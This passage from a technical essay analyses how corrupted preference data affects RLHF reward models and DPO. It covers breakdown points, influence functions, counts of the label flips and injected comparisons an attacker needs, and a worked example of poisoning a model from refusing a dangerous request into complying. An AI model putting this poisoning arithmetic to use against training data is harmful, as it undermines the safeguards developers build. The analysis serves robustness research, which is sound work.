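One wrong comparison with a difference of 10 does as much damage as ten flips. With a difference of 50 it cancels all 100 honest comparisons, and with a difference of 100 it reverses the ranking.

θ = 0 maximizes the likelihood exactly when the feature differences, preferred minus rejected, add up to zero, because at θ = 0 the model gives both labels probability one half and so weights every comparison equally. The honest comparisons add up to 75 − 25 = 50, so an adversary can cancel them with one wrong comparison of size 50, ten of size 5, or fifty of size 1. The rule holds for any number of features, and one comparison can still cancel the total if its feature difference is equal and opposite to it.

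Increasing the planted comparison's feature difference beyond 50 changes the damage very little. The reversed gap never gets much below −0.011, where the model gives B a 50.3% probability of being preferred. This is because the comparison pulls less on the weight as the model gives its label a higher probability. At a feature difference of 100, a weight of −0.011 gives that label a probability of about 75%, so most of the pull is gone. At 1,000, a negative weight even closer to zero is enough.

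The influence function does not capture this. For logistic regression it is proportional to the feature difference, so the gross-error sensitivity is infinite if the features are unbounded. In the example, it predicts that a wrong comparison of size 50 will lower the gap by 2.7, to about −1.6, but the gap actually falls by 1.1, to exactly zero.

### Why added outliers make the fit implode

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model*, proved that this pattern is general. If the original data have a finite maximum likelihood estimate, the one that minimises the log loss, an adversary cannot drive it to infinity by adding points, however many or however extreme. The bound on the estimate does depend on the number of added points. Earlier statisticians had claimed that extreme outliers could make the estimate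 infinite.

The proof compares any candidate fit with θ = 0, which gives every label a probability of one half. In the example with one added comparison, that fit has a total log loss of 101 × ln 2 ≈ 70, whatever the added comparison contains. A positive gap of θ gives a log loss of more than 25θ on B's 25 wins alone, so any gap above 2.8 fits worse than no gap. The honest labels that go against the majority therefore limit how large the estimate can get, which doesn't happen in least squares.

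Nothing similar stops the estimate from shrinking. Croux and colleagues showed that an adversary can push all the slopes as close to zero as they like by adding two points per slope. Their model has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction, which can shift the whole fit to accommodate some of the bad points. A reward model doesn't need an intercept, because it would be a bonus for whichever response is listed first. The cancellation rule shows that without an intercept, a single comparison is enough.

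The damaging points, which Croux and colleagues call bad leverage points, combine a wrong label with extreme inputs. An extreme comparison with the right label is almost harmless. Adding one such comparison to the 100 raises the gap from 1.10 to at most 1.11, because the fit already predicts its label.

They also tried this on a classic medical dataset of 39 observations, which relates breathing to the narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers. They added one observation and moved it steadily further out. The slopes stayed stable when it moved in the direction where its label was right. When it moved in the other direction, the slopes fell towards zero and the share of correctly classified observations dropped close to 50%, no better than guessing.

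Implosion is also harder to notice than explosion. When logistic coefficients explode, so do their standard errors, which lets the analyst see the problem, but there is no such sign when the coefficients shrink to zero. Implosion can also cause a fit that selects features to miss a relevant one. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) simulated one relevant feature among 999 irrelevant ones and used a penalty that drops weak features. As they added 5 and then 10 outliers, the relevant feature's coefficient shrank to the level of the noise.

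These theorems allow feature differences of any size, which exaggerates the danger for language models. The total that wrong comparisons must cancel grows with the dataset. For 20,000 comparisons with the same 3-to-1 split, it would be 10,000, so a single wrong comparison would need a feature difference 10,000 times the usual one. Many language models rule that out by rescaling their last-layer activations to a roughly fixed size. If the largest possible difference is five times the usual one, cancelling the honest data takes one wrong comparison for every ten honest ones, or about 9% of the enlarged dataset, however large the dataset is. Without a cap on the features, the breakdown point would tend to zero as the dataset grows. A tighter cap raises it.

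### Near-certain preferences

A flipped comparison moves the fitted gap more when the preference is lopsided than when it is moderate, even though reversing a lopsided preference takes more flips. Suppose A wins 99 of 100 comparisons, which gives a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.60. One flip makes the record 98 to 2 and reduces the gap to 3.89. This drop of 0.70 is about 13 times the drop from one flip in the 75-of-100 pair, but reversing the ranking takes 50 flips instead of 26. In general, if A wins a share p of n comparisons, one flip moves the gap by roughly 1/(n · p(1 − p)), which grows rapidly as p approaches 0 or 1.

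The movement matters because rewards also determine preferences between options that nobody compared directly. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which the probability of preferring B to C is 0.02. If the probability of preferring A to B is 0.9999, the probability of preferring A to C is 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) If the probability for A over B falls to 0.9801, the probability for A over C falls to 0.50.

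In a dataset with 10,000 comparisons of A and B, that slip corresponds to 198 flips, just under 2%. The model still scores A well above B, so a check on that pair would find little wrong. But it now scores A and C equally, even though the adversary changed no comparisons between them.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons and was never compared with the third. The team varied how often the second beat the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the formula does not predict them, and the team suspects that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training partly caused them. So the experiment shows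 that such jumps happen in a trained model, but it is weaker evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula explains them.

### When every label can be fitted

So far the clean data have had a finite best fit, because B won some of the comparisons. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes the general condition. Labels are separable if some set of weights predicts all of them correctly. Scaling up those weights then always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. A finite optimum exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every set of weights gets at least one label wrong.

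Overlap also determines how many replacements make the estimate explode. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that this number equals the number of observations in overlap for every sensible estimator. In the 75-of-100 example, an adversary must flip all 25 of B's wins. A more robust loss function cannot change this number, because it is a property of the data.

For a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item, the equivalent condition goes back to Lester Ford in 1957. As Fang and colleagues state it, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. Preference data for language models violate this condition almost everywhere if each response has its own score, because annotators usually see a given pair only once or a few times. If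 the rewards stay finite, it is because different responses share features.

Whether sharing is enough depends on the number of features. Candès and Sur cite Thomas Cover's result that when labels are fair coin tosses, large datasets are almost surely separable once there are more than half as many features as observations. For normally distributed features, they proved that this threshold falls as the labels depend more strongly on the features. If a developer has 20,000 comparisons and trains only a linear layer on top of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 activations, the ratio of features to comparisons is about 0.2. Random labels would not be separable at that ratio, but labels that follow the features closely enough would be.

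Developers usually train the whole network, which has billions of weights and can probably fit nearly any set of labels, so the classical results are only a rough guide. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that these results do not carry over directly to its setting, where a single network has to score every prompt and response.

If the network can fit every label, the fit has no finite optimum even on clean data, so it has formally exploded without a single bad comparison. In practice the rewards stay finite because training stops. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models with more features than observations. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps. If it runs forever, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches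 the one that separates the labels by the widest margin. The predictions then become far too confident, whereas stopping at a well-chosen point makes the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

To see what this means for contamination, suppose the 100 comparisons in the 75-of-100 example come from 100 different prompts, and each has a small private feature besides the shared feature that favours A-type responses. The model can then fit all 100 labels, including the 25 that go against the majority. Early in training, the weight on the shared feature changes fastest, because every comparison acts on it, and it comes close to ln 3. If training stops there, the model gives A-type responses on new prompts the correct 75% chance of being preferred. If training continues, the private weights fit the 25 minority labels and the shared weight keeps growing, so the model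 becomes nearly certain that A-type responses are better.

Twenty-six flips reverse the ranking on new prompts in both cases, because the sign of the shared weight follows the majority of comparisons. The early-stopped model then gives the wrong answer a probability just above one half, while the other model gives it a probability close to 1. Real networks are more complicated, but the same bad comparisons can plausibly produce either a slight or a strong preference for the wrong answer, depending on when training stops.

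An explicit penalty on large weights has a similar effect. For a pair with a feature difference of 1 that annotators compared only once, adding (λ/2)θ² to the log loss gives a fitted gap of 1.63 at λ = 0.1 and 3.36 at λ = 0.01. Flipping the label changes the sign of the gap, so a single flip always reverses the pair, and the developer's choice of λ determines the size of the error. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also proved that for each stopping time of gradient descent, there is a penalty whose fitted weights differ from the early-stopped ones by at most 45 degrees in direction and by a factor of less than 3.5 in size.

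Changing the labels can also regularise the fit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) alternates between updating the reward model and replacing the recorded labels with the model's predicted probabilities, so that comparisons that appear rarely in the data change the reward very little. This limits the effect of a few odd comparisons, whether genuine or planted.

Explosion is a poor measure of breakdown for large networks because an unpenalised network that fits every label has already exploded on clean data, while a penalised one never explodes. Davies and Gather's logistic estimator includes a penalty for exactly this purpose. It is more useful to count how many bad comparisons it takes to reverse the model's ranking on clean held-out pairs, with the stopping time and penalty fixed beforehand.

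## Are the two pipelines the same estimator?

The reward-model pipeline and DPO are the same estimator if the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that DPO represents implicitly, and if the policy stage reaches its exact optimum. They then produce the same policy from any dataset, however corrupted, so they have the same breakdown point.

### The proof

Let Π be the set of policies that the language model can represent. Each policy π in Π has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly these rewards, up to an additive constant for each prompt, which does not affect the log loss.

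Fitting the reward model means minimising the log loss over this set of rewards. DPO minimises the same loss over the same set. If the minimum is unique, the fitted reward r̂ is the implicit reward of the DPO policy, up to a constant c(x) for each prompt:

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

The policy stage then turns r̂ into the policy π_ref · exp(r̂/β) / Z. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and π_ref cancels:

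π_ref · exp(r̂/β) / Z = π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref) · exp(c/β) / Z = π_DPO · exp(c/β) / Z

Both this policy and π_DPO are probability distributions over responses, so the factor exp(c/β)/Z must equal 1. What remains is π_DPO.

None of these steps depends on where the comparisons came from. Two procedures that agree on every dataset share an influence function and a breakdown point, including the policy-level breakdown point for any behavioural test. The argument also holds for any other loss that depends only on reward differences, so giving both pipelines the same robust loss would not make them differ.

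Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and stress that it holds for any number of comparisons. Their version with a reference policy fixes β at 1. It also assumes that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies, because they match the reward model to plain log-probabilities instead of log ratios to the reference. They assume a unique minimum for simplicity and add that the argument otherwise applies to sets of solutions. The version for sets is a weaker guarantee for a large network, because many networks fit the same comparisons equally well but rank other responses differently, and the two pipelines could settle on different ones.

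The two pipelines can match even when the comparisons don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as corrupted comparisons usually don't. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with matching reward and policy classes and unlimited data, the two policies are equally good even if neither the true reward nor the best policy is in its class. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same policy from both methods for annotators who disagree with one another, provided that β in DPO equals the penalty strength in the policy stage.

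*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that the two classes match automatically if neither model is limited in what it can represent. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward turns it into the implicit reward of some policy without changing the log loss. Real networks are limited, so for them the match is an assumption.

### The log-linear setting

Most theorems about corrupted preferences use a simplified case called the log-linear setting. The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(x, y), as before. The policy has its own weights and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)). The reference policy has the same form, with weights θ_ref.

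Zhou and colleagues show that both methods then reduce to the same logistic regression. In the DPO loss, the sums that normalise the probabilities cancel, as Z(x) did. The difference between the two implicit rewards is therefore

β(θ − θ_ref) · z

where z is again the feature difference. A reward model has θ · z in the same place. The regression has the same inputs and the same labels in both cases, and only the meaning of its coefficients differs. The true coefficients are θ\* for a reward model and β(θ\* − θ_ref) for DPO. (The symbol θ\* stands for the weights of the true reward in a reward model and for the weights of the best policy in DPO.)

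If w denotes the fitted coefficients, DPO's policy weights θ satisfy w = β(θ − θ_ref), so θ = θ_ref + w/β. The KL-penalised policy stage multiplies the reference policy by exp(w · φ/β) and normalises the result, which gives the same weights.

In the example where A wins 75 of 100 comparisons, the reward gap w is 1.10. The table shows how this gap affects the policy at β = 0.1. It gives the change from the reference policy in the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B.

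| Wins for A flipped | Fitted reward gap | Change in policy log-odds | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 59,049 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 10.46 | about 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 6.19 | 488 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 26 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.67 |

Every row is the same for both pipelines. One flip cuts the odds by about 40%, but the policy still overwhelmingly favours A unless the reference policy strongly favoured B.

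Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and the reward-model pipeline optimise equivalent objectives only if the reference policy never favours a rejected response too strongly. In their theorem, the log-odds it gives the preferred response must exceed −(reward gap)/β for every comparison. Where the log-odds fall below this threshold, even the best KL-penalised policy favours the response that people like less.

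But the theorem compares DPO with a pipeline that optimises the true reward, whereas a real pipeline has to fit its reward to the labels. The theorem therefore doesn't show a difference between two pipelines that learn from the same comparisons. Suppose the reference policy's log-odds for A over B are −12. The reward-model pipeline raises them by 10.99, to −1.01, so its policy still favours B. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the rise in log-odds equals ln 3, which also gives −1.01. DPO increases a pair's log-odds without limit only if all of the pair's labels agree, and in that case the fitted reward also grows without limit. The warning about bad reference policies is correct, but it applies to both methods.

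### The influence of one comparison

Suppose that a new comparison with feature difference z replaces a tiny share ε of the data. It pulls on the coefficients with strength ε(1 − σ(w · z))z, and they move until the other comparisons pull back equally hard. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how quickly that resistance builds up:

H = average of σ(w · zᵢ)(1 − σ(w · zᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ

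Dividing the pull by the resistance gives the influence function of the fit:

IF(z) = H⁻¹ · (1 − σ(w · z)) · z

The middle factor is the residual, the probability the fit gives to the opposite label. In both pipelines, everything is divided by β for the policy weights.

In the example, H is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A vote for B has z = −1 and a residual of 0.75, so its influence is −4. A vote for A has an influence of +1.33. Flipping one label out of 100 removes a vote for A and adds a vote for B, so the predicted change in the reward gap is (−4 − 1.33)/100, or −0.053. The actual change is also −0.053. At β = 0.1, both figures become −0.53 in the policy's log-odds.

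The influence is bounded if the features are bounded. The residual never exceeds 1, and if each response's feature vector has length at most 1, then z has length at most 2. The gross-error sensitivity is then at most 2 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H. The influence can still be very large, because this eigenvalue is small if the comparisons provide little information about some direction in feature space or if most of the preferences are nearly certain.

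The influence is not redescending, however. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under DPO, a flipped label's influence approaches a constant above zero as the label becomes more clearly wrong. If the fit puts the rejected response 10 units of reward above the preferred one, the residual is 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1, so the comparison gets nearly the most weight it can. A redescending loss would give it almost none. The reward model has the same residual and therefore the same weakness.

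### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

The residuals of the two possible labels always add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, build their analysis of label flips on this fact. With its original label, a comparison contributes −β(1 − σ)z to the gradient of the log-linear DPO loss, where σ is the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards give to that label. With the label flipped, it contributes +βσz. The difference is

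βz

which doesn't depend on the policy's current weights. For a linear reward model, the corresponding shift is z. For neural networks the shift still has an exact formula, with gradients of log-probabilities or rewards in place of the features, but it changes as the weights change.

The identity gives a lower bound on the number of flips. Suppose an adversary wants training to end at particular policy weights θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Training can stop there only if the flips contribute exactly −g†. Since z has length at most 2, each flip contributes at most 2β, so

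number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If the adversary accepts a leftover gradient of size up to ε, the numerator becomes ‖g†‖ − ε. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the available shifts must also add up to the right direction. Deciding whether any set of flips does this is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The bound is the same for a reward model. Its gradient at the corresponding reward is g†/β, and each flip shifts that gradient by at most 2, so the β cancels.

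### What β does to robustness

Because β is in the denominator, a small β may seem to protect against flips. Yang, Xu and Lai note that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so that cancelling a fixed g† may take more of them. But g† is not fixed. For the plain DPO loss, it is

g† = −β Σ (1 − σ(β(θ† − θ_ref) · zᵢ)) zᵢ

so the β in front cancels the one in the bound. What remains is the β inside σ. Reaching a given policy takes a change in reward of β(θ† − θ_ref), which shrinks with β. A lower β therefore means that the adversary has to corrupt the reward less to get the same change in behaviour.

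Suppose the reference policy behaves well, favouring A over B with log-odds of 5, or about 148 to 1. The clean comparisons also favour A, and the adversary wants the trained policy to favour B. To succeed, the adversary must push the reward gap below −5β.

| β | Reward gap must fall below | Flips needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 75 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 38 |
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 27 |

The adversary must flip every vote for A at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 they need only one more flip than it takes to reverse the reward. An experiment in which poisoning becomes easier at low β is therefore consistent with the lower bound.

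The effect reverses when the comparisons have to correct the reference policy. If its log-odds for A are −5, the clean data do not make the policy favour A at β = 1. At β = 0.1 they do, but 13 flips undo the correction. At β = 0.01, undoing it takes 24 flips. A low β makes the policy follow the comparisons more closely, which is a weakness only to the extent that the reference policy was already right.

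The loss that Yang, Xu and Lai analyse also contains a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², which the original DPO loss does not have. The penalty adds λ(θ† − θ_ref) to g†, and this term does not shrink as β decreases. With a large enough λ, lowering β can therefore raise the number of flips required, consistent with their reading of the bound.

### Smooth and greedy policies

The KL penalty makes the policy a smooth function of the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that, for a closely related objective, the optimal policy is Lipschitz continuous in the reward, meaning that the policy changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in reward. That objective gives the policy a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With only two responses, A and B, the probability of choosing A changes by at most 1/(4β) per unit change in the reward gap between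 them, which is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 0.01.

A greedy policy picks the response with the highest reward, so a tiny change in reward can change which response it picks. The table shows what happens to the example near the tie if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. Best-of-4 draws four responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Policy | Chance of choosing A after 24 flips | Chance of choosing A after 26 flips |
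|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised, β = 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.01 | 98% | 2% |
| Best-of-4 | 94% | 6% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The reward gap moves only from 0.04 to −0.04. All four policies come to favour B at the same point, so they have the same breakdown point if breakdown is defined by which response the policy favours. They differ in how much warning a developer gets. The first 24 flips leave the greedy policy unchanged, so its influence function on the clean data is zero, and an experiment with light contamination would make it look very robust.

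In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the reward-model pipeline has no KL penalty in its policy stage. Its policy is either greedy or pessimistic, where a pessimistic policy maximises the lowest value consistent with the uncertainty in the fitted reward. The two pipelines use the same regression but turn its coefficients into a policy differently, so their guarantees can differ, mainly in how they depend on coverage.

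### Where the equivalence can fail

At least one of the assumptions fails in practice. Swamy and colleagues started both methods from the same checkpoint and the same comparisons, and still got better summaries when a reward model labelled fresh responses. The candidates are:

- Both models can represent the same rewards. If only the policy class is too limited to contain the truth, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward-model pipeline does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward class is too limited, DPO does at least as well. If both are too limited and one class contains the other, either method can win. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policies close to the reference, where a large β keeps them. There, rewards fall into groups that all lead to the same policy update, and each group contains exactly one of DPO's linearised implicit rewards. DPO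 can thus express any of these updates, but fitting the comparisons within its smaller set of rewards may select a different one.

- Both fits reach the same minimum. If the labels are separable, the result depends on when training stops. With the same step size, plain gradient descent moves DPO's implicit reward only β² times as fast as a linear reward model's, which is 100 times slower at β = 0.1. Penalties on the weights differ by the same factor. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 1 lowers the reward gap in the example from 1.10 to 1.04. The same penalty on the distance between DPO's policy weights and the reference lowers it to 0.20. DPO would then look less sensitive to flips, but only because it had learned less.

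- The policy stage finds the exact optimum. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) simply assumes an oracle that does this. In practice, a reinforcement learning run has to estimate the KL penalty from fresh samples, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out, and it may stop well short of the optimum.

- Both pipelines use the same reference policy and the same β. If the reward-model pipeline uses β = 0.2 and DPO uses 0.1, the same corrupted reward moves DPO's log-odds twice as far.

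- Both pipelines learn from the same comparisons. If the reward model also trains on clean data from elsewhere, the same number of bad comparisons is a smaller share of what it sees.

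## What do the theorems say about which pipeline is easier to corrupt?

Theorems comparing the two pipelines under attack appear to give opposite answers. DPO looks harder to corrupt when measured by the number of comparisons an attacker must inject, but the reward-model pipeline has the better guarantee on the damage from flipped labels. Both results are for the log-linear setting, where the pipelines reduce to the same logistic regression, so any difference must come from something added to that regression. The injection result depends on a penalty on large weights, and the label-flip result depends on a cautious way of choosing the policy, neither of which is part of the standard pipelines.

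### Counting injected comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean dataset until training ends at or very near a target policy. The attacker knows the data and the training procedure, and can write a pair of responses with any feature difference. Let N be the number of clean comparisons, D the distance between the target's policy weights and the reference policy's, and w† the reward weights that lead to the target. Apart from rounding and a small tolerance for missing the target, their bounds on the smallest number of added comparisons are

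n_DPO ≥ λD²/c − N

n_RM ≤ (λ‖w†‖² + 2N‖w†‖)/c

where RM stands for the reward-model pipeline and c ≈ 0.278. Both losses include a ridge penalty of strength λ, which discourages large weights. It is (λ/2)‖w‖² for the reward model and (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for DPO. Dividing one bound by the other gives their Theorem 6.1:

n_DPO ≥ κ₁ · n_RM, where κ₁ = (λD² − cN) / (λ‖w†‖² + 2N‖w†‖)

Because D is in the numerator, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes relatively less susceptible as the target moves away from the reference policy.

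The constant c is the most that one planted comparison can contribute towards the target reward. If the target reward gives a planted pair a reward gap of t, the comparison contributes t/(1 + e^t). This is small when t is small, because the two responses barely differ, and when t is large, because the target reward already predicts the label. The maximum is 0.278, at t ≈ 1.28. For training to stop at the target, the planted comparisons' contributions must balance the ridge penalty and the clean comparisons' pull away from the target.

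### Where DPO's advantage comes from

Without clean data, the bounds become λ‖w†‖²/c for the reward-model pipeline and λD²/c for DPO. Nika and colleagues do not work out the ratio for pipelines that share the same features, but it takes one line. Moving the policy weights by a distance D then takes reward weights of length βD, so

n_DPO / n_RM = D² / (βD)² = 1/β²

At β = 0.1, the attacker needs 100 times as many comparisons to corrupt DPO as to corrupt the pipeline with a separate reward model. In this case the ratio doesn't depend on the distance D, because a more distant target raises both counts by the same factor.

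The factor of 100 comes entirely from the ridge penalty. At β = 0.1, moving the policy weights by 10 requires moving the reward model's weights by only 1. The same λ therefore penalizes DPO 100 times as heavily for the same change in behaviour, whether the change comes from corrupted or honest comparisons. If the developer multiplied DPO's λ by β², the two attacks would need the same number of comparisons.

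The ratio grows without limit as β falls. At β = 0 the reward-model pipeline produces a greedy policy, so the attacker only needs a reward that ranks the target's responses first by a small margin. Nika and colleagues' bound for that case shrinks with the square of the margin, so a single planted comparison can be enough if there are no clean comparisons.

### How clean comparisons shrink the advantage

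Clean comparisons resist the attacker equally in both pipelines. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request with odds of 148 to 1, and the attacker wants the trained policy to comply with the same odds. Suppose also that refusing and complying differ by 1 on a single feature. The log-odds must then move from 5 to −5, so D is 10, and at β = 0.1 the reward must favour complying by 1. If every clean comparison on this feature favours refusal, each one resists the target reward with strength 0.731, and the attacker has to satisfy

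reward-model pipeline: 0.278n = 0.731N + λ · 1²

DPO: 0.278n = 0.731N + λ · 10²

With λ = 1, the attacker needs the following numbers of added comparisons.

| Clean comparisons favouring refusal | Added for the reward-model pipeline | Added for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 360 |
| 100 | 267 | 622 |
| 42,537 | 111,677 | 112,033 |

DPO's advantage is a factor of 100 before rounding in the top row and a factor of 2.3 in the middle row. It is only 0.3% in the bottom row, which uses the size of Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. The top row is relevant to backdoors because no honest comparison contains the trigger. A ridge penalty could make DPO harder to backdoor if the model treats prompts with the trigger as quite separate from ordinary ones.

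Theorem 6.1 is too loose to show any of this. Its lower bound for DPO subtracts N, as if every clean comparison could help the attacker. With λ = 1 and 42,537 clean comparisons, the bound is above zero only if D exceeds about 109. In the example, where D is 10, 360 clean comparisons are enough to keep the bound from being above zero. For κ₁ to exceed 1 with 42,537 clean comparisons and β = 0.1, D would have to be about 8,600.

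Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for targets close to the reference policy, but consider this a mild restriction because an attacker's target is usually far from it. But a distance of 10 is enough to turn near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. A κ₁ below 1 also doesn't show that DPO is easier to corrupt, because κ₁ compares a lower bound for one pipeline with an upper bound for the other.

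### The same error term for flipped labels

Zhou and colleagues analyse the strong adversary described earlier, who can set up to a share α of the labels. Their bound on the error of the fitted coefficients applies to the regression that the pipelines share. Apart from constants and minor terms, it is

error ≤ √α/γ + √(d/N)/γ

where d is the number of features and N is now the total number of comparisons. The error is the typical mistake in the reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of rewards that the analysis allows. If the reward weights have length at most B, then γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^−B). More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

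The square root covers the case where an adversary concentrates on a rare feature. Suppose only 0.5% of the comparisons involve some feature, and the adversary flips enough of them to make the feature's learned reward off by 1. The root-mean-square error over the whole dataset is √0.005, or about 0.07, even though the model is completely wrong about that feature.

The bound improves under uniform coverage, which means that the comparisons vary by at least a fixed amount ξ in every direction of feature space. The corruption term then becomes α/(γξ), and Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this dependence on α and ξ is the best possible. With d features of bounded size, ξ is at most about 1/d, so the term is at least of order dα. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound of order dα for any method that learns from such data, so it applies to both pipelines.

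With 4,096 features, dα reaches 1 when α is 0.024%, or about 10 of 42,537 comparisons. So few can matter because the local contamination rate can be much higher than α. If 4,096 unrelated behaviours share the dataset equally, each has about ten comparisons, and an adversary can ruin one behaviour by corrupting its ten.

Privacy noise makes label flips more harmful in both pipelines if the adversary acts after the noise is added. Zhou and colleagues correct for the known flip rate of randomised response by rescaling the labels in the loss, which also magnifies the effect of any labels the adversary changed afterwards. At a privacy parameter of 1, the rescaling multiplies the corruption term by about 2.2. The corruption term does not grow if the adversary acts before the noise is added.

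### Coverage and pessimism

The pipelines differ when Zhou and colleagues turn the error in the coefficients into a guarantee about the policy. They measure how much average reward the trained policy loses relative to a comparator, which can be any policy the developer might have hoped for. Again leaving out constants, the corruption terms are

reward-model pipeline: √(d · κ(comparator)) · √α/γ

DPO: B · √κ(worst policy) · √α/γ

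Since B is typically of order √d, the important difference is in κ, which measures coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the responses a policy would produce. κ is large when coverage is poor, meaning that those responses differ from the reference policy's in ways that rarely appear in the data. It is often much larger in the DPO guarantee, which requires the data to cover every policy in the class, than in the reward-model guarantee, which requires them to cover only one good comparator.

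This advantage comes from the pessimistic policy stage, which picks the policy whose worst-case improvement over the reference policy is largest.

Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons concern everyday requests and 100 concern a rare medical question, on which honest annotators preferred the cautious answer 75 times. An adversary who flips 50 of those 75 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, leaves the cautious answer with only 25 wins. Unless the reference policy strongly favoured the cautious answer, both DPO and a reward model followed by a KL-penalised policy stage then favour the reckless one. A greedy policy always picks the reckless answer. A pessimistic policy stage that allows for 0.5% corruption treats either answer as possibly better, because 50 flips could have produced the observed labels. Its safest choice is to leave the medical answers as the reference policy had them and improve only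 on everyday requests. The resulting policy is nearly as good as a comparator that does exactly that, and the data cover this comparator well.

This kind of pessimism requires the developer to know an upper limit on α, because the set of plausible rewards has to be wide enough to allow for the corruption. If the limit is too high, the policy stays closer to the reference than it needs to.

Ordinary PPO does not include this step, and its KL penalty is a weak substitute for pessimism. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the exact optimum can make a response up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference policy does. *The Importance of Online Data* conjectures that this pipeline has no meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the optimal policy, because the KL penalty is too weak to enforce pessimism. It also notes that the known method with such a guarantee is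 too computationally demanding for language models. We can therefore conclude little about a standard PPO pipeline from Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also rely on pessimism. They add a trimmed reward fit, which leaves out the comparisons the model predicts worst. Their adversary is stronger than Zhou and colleagues' because it can change the responses as well as the labels. The error bound shrinks as the corruption falls, at a rate that depends on coverage.

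| Coverage assumption | Dependence on the corrupted share α | Reduction when α falls from 4% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | α · exp(√log(1/α)) | 4.8 times |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √α | 2.8 times |
| Low relative condition number | α^(1/4) for small α | 1.7 times |

The relative condition number (κ in Zhou and colleagues' bounds) and the generalised coverage ratio both measure how well the data cover a single target policy. Zhou and colleagues improve the last rate to √α for an adversary who can change only labels. They also report that a proof error in an earlier version omitted a factor of 1/γ from the uniform-coverage bound. Mandal and colleagues do not analyse DPO, so their results can't show which pipeline is easier to corrupt.

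### Why DPO needs wider coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO can fail even on clean data if the reference policy does not cover every response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy only ever produces the first two, and training leaves DPO's implicit reward for each of those two too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, each then gets e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 10% must go to the third response, although the data contain nothing about it. If the rewards are too low by 0.1, the third response gets 63%. Training cannot correct this because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and the errors cancel in that difference.

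The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, because the policy produces a response that the reference never does. In the reward-model pipeline, the exact solution multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/β), so the third response keeps a probability of zero whatever finite reward the reward model gives it. Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the divergence is finite but can still be very large.

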